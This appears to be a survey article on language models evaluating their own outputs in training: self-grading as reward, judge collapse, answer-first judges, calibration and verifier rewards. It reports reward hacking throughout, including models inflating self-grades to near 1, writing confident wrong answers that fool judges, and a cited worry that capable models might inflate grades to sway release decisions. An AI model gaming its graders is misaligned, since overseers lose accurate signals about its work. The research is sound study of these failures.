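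A harsher prompt could help by breaking ties, since a model that scores every answer 5 gives no basis for choosing a pair. Lowering the average alone can't help, because only the order of the scores determines the pairs.

Much recent work uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward:

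advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A constant added to every reward cancels out here as well, so a grader can be equally lenient toward all answers without doing harm. The problem is a grader that rates some wrong answers above right ones, especially if training can make those wrong answers more common.

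Training is also risky when the model writes its grade as part of the output that earns the reward, because the easiest thing to learn is to give higher grades. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the grader changes only as a side effect of learning to write better answers. A developer can prevent even that change by using a frozen copy of the original model as the grader.

### When the grade is the reward

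In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Hans Ethan Ting tested whether letting a model grade itself leads to "wireheading", by which they mean raising a reward by manipulating how it is measured, without doing the task better. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and an honest grader would give the model's work at most *r*, which is less than 1. They argue that if the model can always give itself a 1, doing so earns it at least 1 − *r* more each time than honest grading would, however bad the work is.

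Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were trained under three conditions. In the first, the reward was the true score and the model didn't grade itself. In the second, the model graded itself, but the reward was still the true score. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same grading prompt, so any difference between them comes from using the model's grade as the reward.

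When Llama was trained to write one-sentence news summaries with its own grade as the reward, that grade climbed to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. With the true score as the reward, the true score reached about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when the true score did.

The true score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. A good summary in different words can score far below 1, so part of the 0.55 gap may come from comparing two different scales. On simple arithmetic and film reviews, where right answers are clear, models whose grades didn't affect their reward showed almost no inflation or graded themselves slightly too low. When the grade set the reward, models inflated their grades on all three tasks, though only by about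 0.20 on the reviews.

A model that inflates its own grades doesn't always lose its ability to do the task. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. But once a model gives every answer full marks, good and bad answers get the same reward, so the model can no longer learn anything about the task from it.

Capping grades wouldn't solve this. If a program lowered every grade above 0.95 to 0.95, the model would still get the most reward by always giving itself top marks. Africa and Ting instead recommend separating the grade from the reward. They warn that more capable models might still inflate their grades to influence later decisions about whether to release them. Their experiments, with two small models and 500 rounds of training, don't test that possibility.

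### Collapse under a fixed question

Even when grading is a separate call from answering, the model can still learn to write answers that fool the grader. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without using the correct answers. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward.

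When the model was trained on its own scores, its accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as when it was trained with the correct answers. The program read only boxed answers, so part of the rise in both versions may come from learning the required format.

When training continued well beyond this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or declaring that "the only logical conclusion" was that it was correct. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the grader tends to accept confident statements, and that training reinforced solutions that exploited this weakness.

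Using more graders didn't prevent the collapse. Averaging the verdicts of the model itself and three frozen models from other developers made the reward smoother, but training still produced phrases that most of the graders accepted. Freezing the grader also made little difference. Accuracy was about the same with a frozen copy of Qwen as with the version that changed during training, and it began to decline with frozen Gemma and SmolLM graders.

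When Rentschler and Roberts showed the grader the correct answers to 10% of the questions, accuracy remained stable throughout the longer training. With 1%, accuracy fell only slightly.

The logarithm may help explain why so few are enough. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the grader detects a wrong answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001, the reward is about −6.9. One such answer can therefore cancel out about 70 small gains from persuasive phrasing. The low reward affects training only if other answers to that question get a different reward, because the program subtracts the group's average.

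Self-grading could also teach a model things that an answer key can't. In another experiment, the model saw the correct answer during training and a random wrong one during testing. Training on correct answers taught it to justify whatever answer it was given, and so did asking the grader whether the answer was correct. When the grader was asked instead whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, the model learned to ignore the wrong answers and solved over 80% of the problems.

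### Favourable results

Other experiments have avoided collapse. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (*RLSR*), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The judge saw only the question and the final answer, so the model couldn't raise its score with a persuasive explanation.

On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a calculation reaching a target number from a given set of numbers, the self-judged model improved by about 20% over its starting level, as much as one trained with an exact checker. This worked with only one of four judging prompts, the one most explicit about what to check. With the other three, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its true performance suffered. Simonds and colleagues found the working prompt by comparing the judge's verdicts with an exact checker's, so setting up the method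 required ground truth, even though the training didn't use it.

On simple integration problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. The model still improved, although the share of wrong answers the judge accepted slowly rose. An imperfect grader can be useful as long as its mistakes aren't easy to trigger on purpose.

Simonds and colleagues then had the model write its own practice problems as well, and tested it on the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee. It scored 43%, eight points more than before training and one point more than GPT-4o. The exam has only 20 problems, so eight points is less than two problems, and the lead over GPT-4o means very little. The score eventually levelled off, and they attributed this to the limits of the frozen judge.

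A more cautious design adds a small self-score to a reliable reward. In *StraTA*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to act in simulated environments, including ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and WebShop. The model wrote a strategy before it began and earned most of its reward for completing the task. Afterwards it reread what it had done and flagged every step that neither followed the strategy nor helped complete the task. Each flagged step lost 0.1 points, while success earned at most 1. The model got no reward for flagging, so it had no direct incentive to flag less.

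Over the first 50 training steps, the accuracy of the flags rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, measured against GPT-5.5's labels, which aren't ground truth. By that measure, the model got better at telling good steps from bad ones. The fall in the share of bad steps, from about 62% to 31%, could raise accuracy by itself, but the reported figures also imply that the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate rose from about 0.44 to 0.80.

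Xue and colleagues also varied the weight of the self-judgment, using a 3B model and smaller training batches. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Points lost per flagged step | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (no self-judgment) | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| 0.01 | 84.5 | 73.3 |
| 0.1 | 88.6 | 73.4 |
| 1.0 | 87.1 | 61.8 |

On WebShop, a small penalty added almost nine points and a large one subtracted nearly three. A penalty of 0.01 worked as well as one ten times larger because the training method divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. When several attempts do about equally well, even a tiny difference in reward therefore produces a large difference in advantage. The ALFWorld results show no clear pattern.

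GPT-5.5 also checked 200 attempts in each environment for cases where the model only appeared to follow its strategy. It confirmed no cases, but flagged 1.5% of the attempts on ALFWorld and 3% on WebShop as suspicious.

### Agreement as a reward

Training can also reward a model's answers for agreeing with one another, without asking the model to judge them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common result and 0 otherwise.

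Training a model to give its most common answer can raise accuracy even if the model learns no new mathematics. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the right answer is the most common one and appears 60% of the time, while on the other 40 it appears only 15% of the time and a wrong answer is more common. Overall, the model is right 42% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model loses its occasional right answers to the other 40 problems. To exceed 60%, it has to learn something on one problem that helps it with another.

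After training on either of two problem sets, the model did about as well on new competition problems as a version trained with the correct answers. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training. On a third set, DAPO, it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the performance that the version trained with correct answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

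Giving identical answers earns a perfect reward because they always agree. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to tell when accuracy has peaked. *Co-RL* (2026) also reports that training on a majority vote collapses if it continues too long.

Other methods reward the model's confidence, which can be measured from a single answer. One gives a higher reward when the model's probabilities for each next word are further from uniform, and another when the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, is lower. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that some of the reported gains from such rewards may come from data contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems in training.

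Whether an agreement reward collapses also depends on the training problems. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model invent short Python programs and then predict what they would print. In some training runs, the system executed each program twice and kept it only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. In others, it kept almost every program. The table shows the share of correct predictions on test programs, which was about 0.14 before training.

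| What the reward depended on | Only programs that passed the check | No check |
|---|---|---|
| The program's real output | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| The model's own outputs and agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 |

With the check, the model did nearly as well without seeing the real outputs as with them, but both versions collapsed when the check was removed. Many of the unchecked programs had no single correct output, for example because they printed a set in an order that changed between runs. When Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language where every program has exactly one output, rewarding agreement still caused a collapse, but rewarding the real output did not.

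The check never shows whether the model's prediction is right, but it adds outside information because a computer has to run the program. A developer would need a similar source of outside information for essays or legal advice, which can't be run.

When the system let through 5% of the programs that had failed the check, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the test programs held steady until the system let through a much larger share, so a developer who watched only test results would have noticed the problem late.

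## Graders that answer first and graders trained for accuracy

A model trained on its own grades can learn to write wrong answers that the grader accepts. One remedy is to have the grader solve the problem first, then compare its answer with the one it is grading. Another is to train the grader on answers known to be right or wrong, and reward accurate grades rather than high ones. Both can make self-scores much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But answering first helps only if the grader can solve the problem, and training works less well on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

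### Convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge shown an answer mostly rates how plausible it looks. To test this, Zhou had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and grade them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used the verdicts for preference training and repeated the process once. A program checked the model's accuracy on separate test questions, using an answer key not used in grading or training.

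| Qwen3-4B on 1,319 test questions | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts (one run) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| TPR − FPR (one run) | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The model's accuracy didn't change, but by the end its verdicts gave almost no indication of which answers were right. This happened even though the grading prompt described the judge as "a strict educational grader" and instructed it to solve the problem independently.

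Accuracy was this low because Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format without visible reasoning, to leave plenty of room for errors. When the model could reason in writing, it got 84% right on a related set of questions, and after training its pass rate was only 8.6 points above its accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the final pass rate was slightly below the accuracy.

A control experiment suggests that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, and changed nothing else, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about three points.

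Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted many of the wrong answers. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers at the start of training and 92% at the end, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 48% to 57%. Zhou then formed a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three did. It still accepted 55% of the final wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average over three runs. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward made things worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges.

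When Gemma 3 12B both wrote and graded the answers, its pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two.

### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

Zhou derives a limit on the gap between the pass rate and accuracy. The derivation starts from the identity used earlier to describe a judge:

pass rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

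gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

The last term counts right answers that the judge rejects, and can only reduce the gap. The FPR can't be more than 1. Therefore

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

If 20 of 100 answers are right, the judge can overstate the number of right answers by at most 80.

This bound only restates the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiment does show how close a judge can come to the limit. The gap reached 73.5 of a possible 79.1 points without visible reasoning, and 8.6 of a possible 16.4 with it.

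The bound applies to the level of the scores, so it gives little assurance that any individual verdict is correct. In the test with reasoning, the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers, and the judge still accepted 54% of those wrong answers after training.

### Writing an answer before grading

Zhou tried two ways to make the judge check answers more carefully. The first was a prompt telling it to work out the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure. The second required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing, and to accept the answer being graded only if the two matched. In both cases, the judge could see the answer it was grading from the start.

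Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers with the first prompt and 1.2% with the second. These figures come from a sample of 128 answers, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. On the full test set, Zhou hid the answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, a discrimination of 0.96.

A second bound explains why this works. Suppose the judge accepts an answer only when it matches the judge's own. If the answer is wrong and the two match, the judge's answer must be wrong too. So among wrong answers,

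FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on those questions

Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts a given answer only if the two match. If the judge solves 93 of 100 questions for which the given answer is wrong, it can accept at most 7 of those wrong answers. The actual number is usually lower, because two wrong answers to the same question often differ. The judge must reach its answer independently, since a judge that copies the answer it is grading loses the accuracy it would have had alone.

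The method also worked as a training reward. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs, so the pass rate didn't inflate. The reward prevented harm, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

These results are of limited use for ordinary self-evaluation, because anyone with access to such a judge could use its answers directly. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% when it wrote the answers in the restricted format.

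When a model grades its best attempts, the wrong answers are on questions it finds hard. If it would solve only 20% of those questions on a second attempt, the bound allows a false positive rate of up to 80%. The actual rate depends on how often the model repeats the same mistake, because answering first then only checks whether two attempts agree, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

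Part of the improvement may also come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In the experiments with Gemma's answers, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that answered first could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on.

### When the grader can't solve the problem

Zhou also tested best-of-N selection on programming problems, without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and graded them itself, and hidden unit tests showed which programs worked. With one program per problem, the share the model passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When the model picked from 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%, so nearly all the apparent improvement was false.

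Making the judge write its own solution first reduced the gap for a larger judge but increased it for the model that had written the programs:

| Judge | Gap when grading directly | Gap when answering first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |

The smaller judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, so comparing programs with them didn't help. A 14B judge had a gap of 22.5 points when it answered first, about the same as the 8B judge's.

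Programs are also harder to match than numbers. Two correct programs can look very different, so the judge has to decide whether a program agrees with the judge's own solution, and it can make another mistake there. For an essay or a piece of advice, it isn't clear what a match would mean. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but hasn't tried this.

In the programming experiments, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 10% of working programs and none of the broken ones when given a strict prompt. With a balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of working programs and 92% of broken ones. Its pass rate was much higher with the balanced prompt, but its discrimination was at most 0.10 with either prompt.

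Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with more recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs over 12 rounds, and the two best from each round served as examples for the next. Half of a program's score came from unit tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8. A separate set of hidden tests showed whether the programs really worked. Two of the four tasks were easy enough that Sonnet solved them from the start. On the other two, Gozel counted how many of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests:

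| Task | Direct grading, two runs | Answering first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, many programs merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. Opus found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks. Having Opus answer first fixed this because its own solution happened to be right. On the second task, Opus's solution accepted some badly written durations that it should have rejected. In one run, the programs ended up scoring exactly the same as Opus's solution on the hidden tests, while their overall score was 0.99.

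The success on intervals may have been partly luck, because Opus wrote its own solution only once, at the start of each run, and in separate trials it solved that task one time in three. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it three times out of three. When Haiku graded directly, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. A stronger model therefore isn't always a better judge of a given task.

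Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated graders, recommends having the judge solve a few tasks and running hidden tests on its solutions before relying on this method. The trials cost a few pence per judge. Gozel examined 24 grading setups in popular software, and none required the judge to commit to an answer first. Nine told it to work step by step with the answer already in view, much like the prompt that failed in Zhou's test.

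Committing to written notes about the answers is different from committing to an independent solution. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 write down evidence about each of two answers, then choose between them with only those notes in view. Their agreement with human preferences was 4.3 and 5.6 points lower than when they wrote similar notes and chose with the answers still visible. The notes probably left out details that mattered, and the models couldn't go back to check.

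### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also learn to grade itself more accurately if training penalises it for being wrong about its own answers. In Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and states a confidence *q*, the probability that the answer is right. A program compares the answer with the correct one and sets *y* to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

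reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The squared term is the Brier penalty, which meteorologists have long used to score weather forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the whole reward simplifies to 2*qy* − *q*². The reward is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
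|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model does best by stating 60%. In general, if the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The average score is highest when *q* = *p*, so exaggerating always lowers it. An honest model averages *p*², so it can raise its score by finding answers that are more likely to be right. By contrast, when a model's own grade is its reward, it always earns more by claiming 100%.

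If log loss, another common way to score probabilities, replaced the Brier penalty, the model could score higher by deliberately answering wrong. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with this reward and compared it with a version rewarded only for right answers. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

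| Test | Measure | Rewarded for right answers only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics | Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | AUROC | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Calibration error measures how closely confidence scores match accuracy, not whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. A model that is right 63% of the time could state 63% for every answer and have no calibration error, but its scores would be useless for choosing between answers. The order of the scores also improved, though much less dramatically than calibration error. AUROC, the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, rose from no better than guessing to about two in three. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained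 to spot wrong answers did better, with an AUROC of 0.78.

Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The benefit only partly carried over to other tasks. On six kinds of question not used in training, the HotpotQA model's average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary version. The HotpotQA model was still overconfident, and sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

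*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from confidence values that the model actually produces. If the model never states a confidence below 90%, training can't teach it that 40% would have earned more. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that the changes that most improve an overconfident model's accuracy tend to worsen its calibration. RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy in these experiments, but the proof suggests that accuracy and calibration may be harder to balance elsewhere.

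### Reading a score from one extra token

A model doesn't have to write a grade at all. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, train it to encode its verdict in the probability of a single unused token, one that never appears in normal text. When the model finishes an answer, a program looks up how likely that token would be to come next. The score is

score = 0.1 × (log-probability of the token + 23)

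The 23 is there because the original Qwen model gives the token a log-probability of about −23, whatever the question or answer. During training, a program checks each answer against the correct one, and training pushes the score towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. A score of 1 corresponds to a log-probability of −13, which means the token's probability rises from about one in ten billion to about two in a million. This is still so low that the token almost never appears in the text. At test time, a score above 0.5 counts as "correct".

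This takes one extra step of computation, compared with hundreds or thousands for a written assessment.

Yang and colleagues scored the verdicts by the harmonic mean of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which is low if either share is low. For Qwen2.5 7B, this score, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, rose from 49.2% with ordinary training to 79.6%. The higher score implies a TPR − FPR of at least 0.59. A separate reward model about ten times as large scored 80.0% when judging the same answers. Qwen's accuracy at solving the problems barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.7%.

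The ordinary version had to judge its answers through a written prompt it hadn't been trained for, so the 30-point gain partly reflects a weak starting point. The comparison with the larger reward model is more impressive.

Results were weaker on general reasoning questions than in mathematics, at 65–70% during training. A program couldn't reliably check the general reasoning answers, so a small model judged them instead, and Yang and colleagues suspect that its mistakes limited what the model being trained could learn. Adding the self-score to the training reward slightly improved the mathematics results but harmed general reasoning, so they left it out of the reward for general reasoning.

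### Learning to predict another judge's scores

Open-ended answers usually have no answer key, so Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained models to predict how GPT-5.4 would score their answers. The model wrote an answer and then rated it from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and GPT-5.4 rated the same answer on the same scales.

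The method alternates between two kinds of training. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards answers that GPT-5.4 rates highly and self-scores that are close to its ratings. In the second, GPT-5.4's ratings replace the model's self-scores, and the model learns to reproduce only those numbers, not the answer text. These training examples cover the full range of scores, because a model trained mostly on middling answers would learn to predict middling scores.

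Closeness to GPT-5.4 is measured as

(1 − average error / 9)²

which equals 1 for perfect predictions. On a test set called HelpSteer2, Qwen3-4B scored 0.632 after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. Training on 160 examples raised this to 0.731, while a version of RLCR adapted to the task reached 0.675 with about 5,000. In terms of the nine-point scale, the typical error fell from about 1.8 points to 1.3.

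Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model could already judge its answers to a large extent, and that training mostly brought this ability out. The small number of examples supports that view. But the training went through them 15 times, each time with new answers and new ratings from GPT-5.4, so the model learned from more than 160 ratings. The starting score of 0.632 is also hard to interpret, because a model could score fairly well by always predicting typical ratings.

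The predictions' agreement with two judges that weren't used in training also rose, from 0.585 to 0.670 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.651 to 0.709 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model had therefore learned more than patterns specific to GPT-5.4's ratings. But all three judges are language models, and the study included no human ratings. If all three overrate the same kind of convincing wrong answer, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will overrate it too.

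### Training a model to find faults in its proofs

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues combined a trained grader with a reward for accurate self-assessment. They had mathematicians score machine-written proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0, then trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's faults and scores it. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's.

A verifier could still earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing faults. To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, a step they call meta-verification. With this check included in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The checking model also measured this quality, so the gain may be somewhat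 overstated.

They then trained a model to write proofs and noticed that it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. To change this, they had it write a self-assessment after each proof and used the reward

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-assessment

The verifier scores the proof, and the self-score is more accurate the closer it is to the verifier's score. The table shows the rewards when the written self-assessment gets full marks for quality.

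| Verifier's score | Self-score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting that a proof has failed is better than falsely claiming success, but writing a correct proof is best. In practice, a false claim would usually lose more than the table shows, because the assessment behind it would also be poor.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had it assess each new proof many times and used meta-verification to check any faults it reported. If several assessments with the lowest score passed this check, the proof got that score. If no assessment found a real fault, the proof got a 1. These automatic scores completely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training, and they agreed well with experts' judgments in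 spot checks.

The final model both wrote and graded the proofs. In one test, it produced 32 chains of revised proofs for each problem, and the proofs it rated highest were clearly better than average. This is relevant evidence for self-evaluation, although the quality ratings again came from the team's own verifier.

Human experts marked the proofs for the hardest competitions. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, then revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score that year was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 assessments. On problems it did not fully solve, the model could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

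These results show that a model can learn to grade its own proofs well enough to guide a long search. It's unclear how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed, because the team didn't report a version trained without it. The method also relied on expert scores at the start, and proofs have relatively clear standards of correctness. Such a grader would probably be harder to build for business plans.

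### Exact checks

An exact check replaces part of the model's judgment with a calculation that isn't affected by persuasive wording or by a model's preference for its own work. But someone still has to decide what to calculate, and how useful the result is depends on that decision.

Unit tests remove the need to guess what a program does, but only on the inputs tested. In Gozel's interval task, every faulty program passed all the visible tests because none of those tests included two intervals that were close together without touching. Hidden tests with random inputs caught the error immediately.

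Tests can also be wrong. Gozel checked the hidden tests by writing 16 deliberately broken programs, and the tests caught 15. Two of the tests required behaviours that weren't in the instructions, though removing them didn't change how many bad programs had been rated highly. A model that writes its own tests can repeat in them the misunderstanding that caused the errors in its program.

Mathematical software can do something similar for calculations. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets a model use programs that solve equations, count cases and check constraints. The model first tests its final answer against the conditions in the problem, then checks the reasoning that led to it. Both checks must pass on the same version of the solution, so the model must repeat them after any revision.

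The two checks catch different mistakes. Suppose a problem asks for all solutions of *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 and the model answers *x* = 2. Substituting 2 into the equation confirms that it is a solution, but the grader has to check the reasoning to find that *x* = 3 is missing.

Across 170 competition problems and seven model settings, the method was on average 13.5 points more accurate than the best existing method that Zou and colleagues tested. But the software only supplies evidence, and the model still chooses what to check and decides whether the solution passes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the software's contribution, because the method adds a second kind of check and a new way of organising revisions.

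Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, leaves much less to the model's judgment. The model has to write both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Shao and colleagues note that a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. A model can therefore try thousands of proofs and keep the first one Lean accepts, without the risk that a longer search will find a convincing but wrong proof.

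That guarantee applies to the theorem as written in Lean, which may not be the theorem someone wanted. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A model that translates a problem about differences without allowing for this could produce a valid proof of a different statement. Lean can't detect the mismatch because it checks only the translated version. A person or another model has to compare the two statements, which is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.
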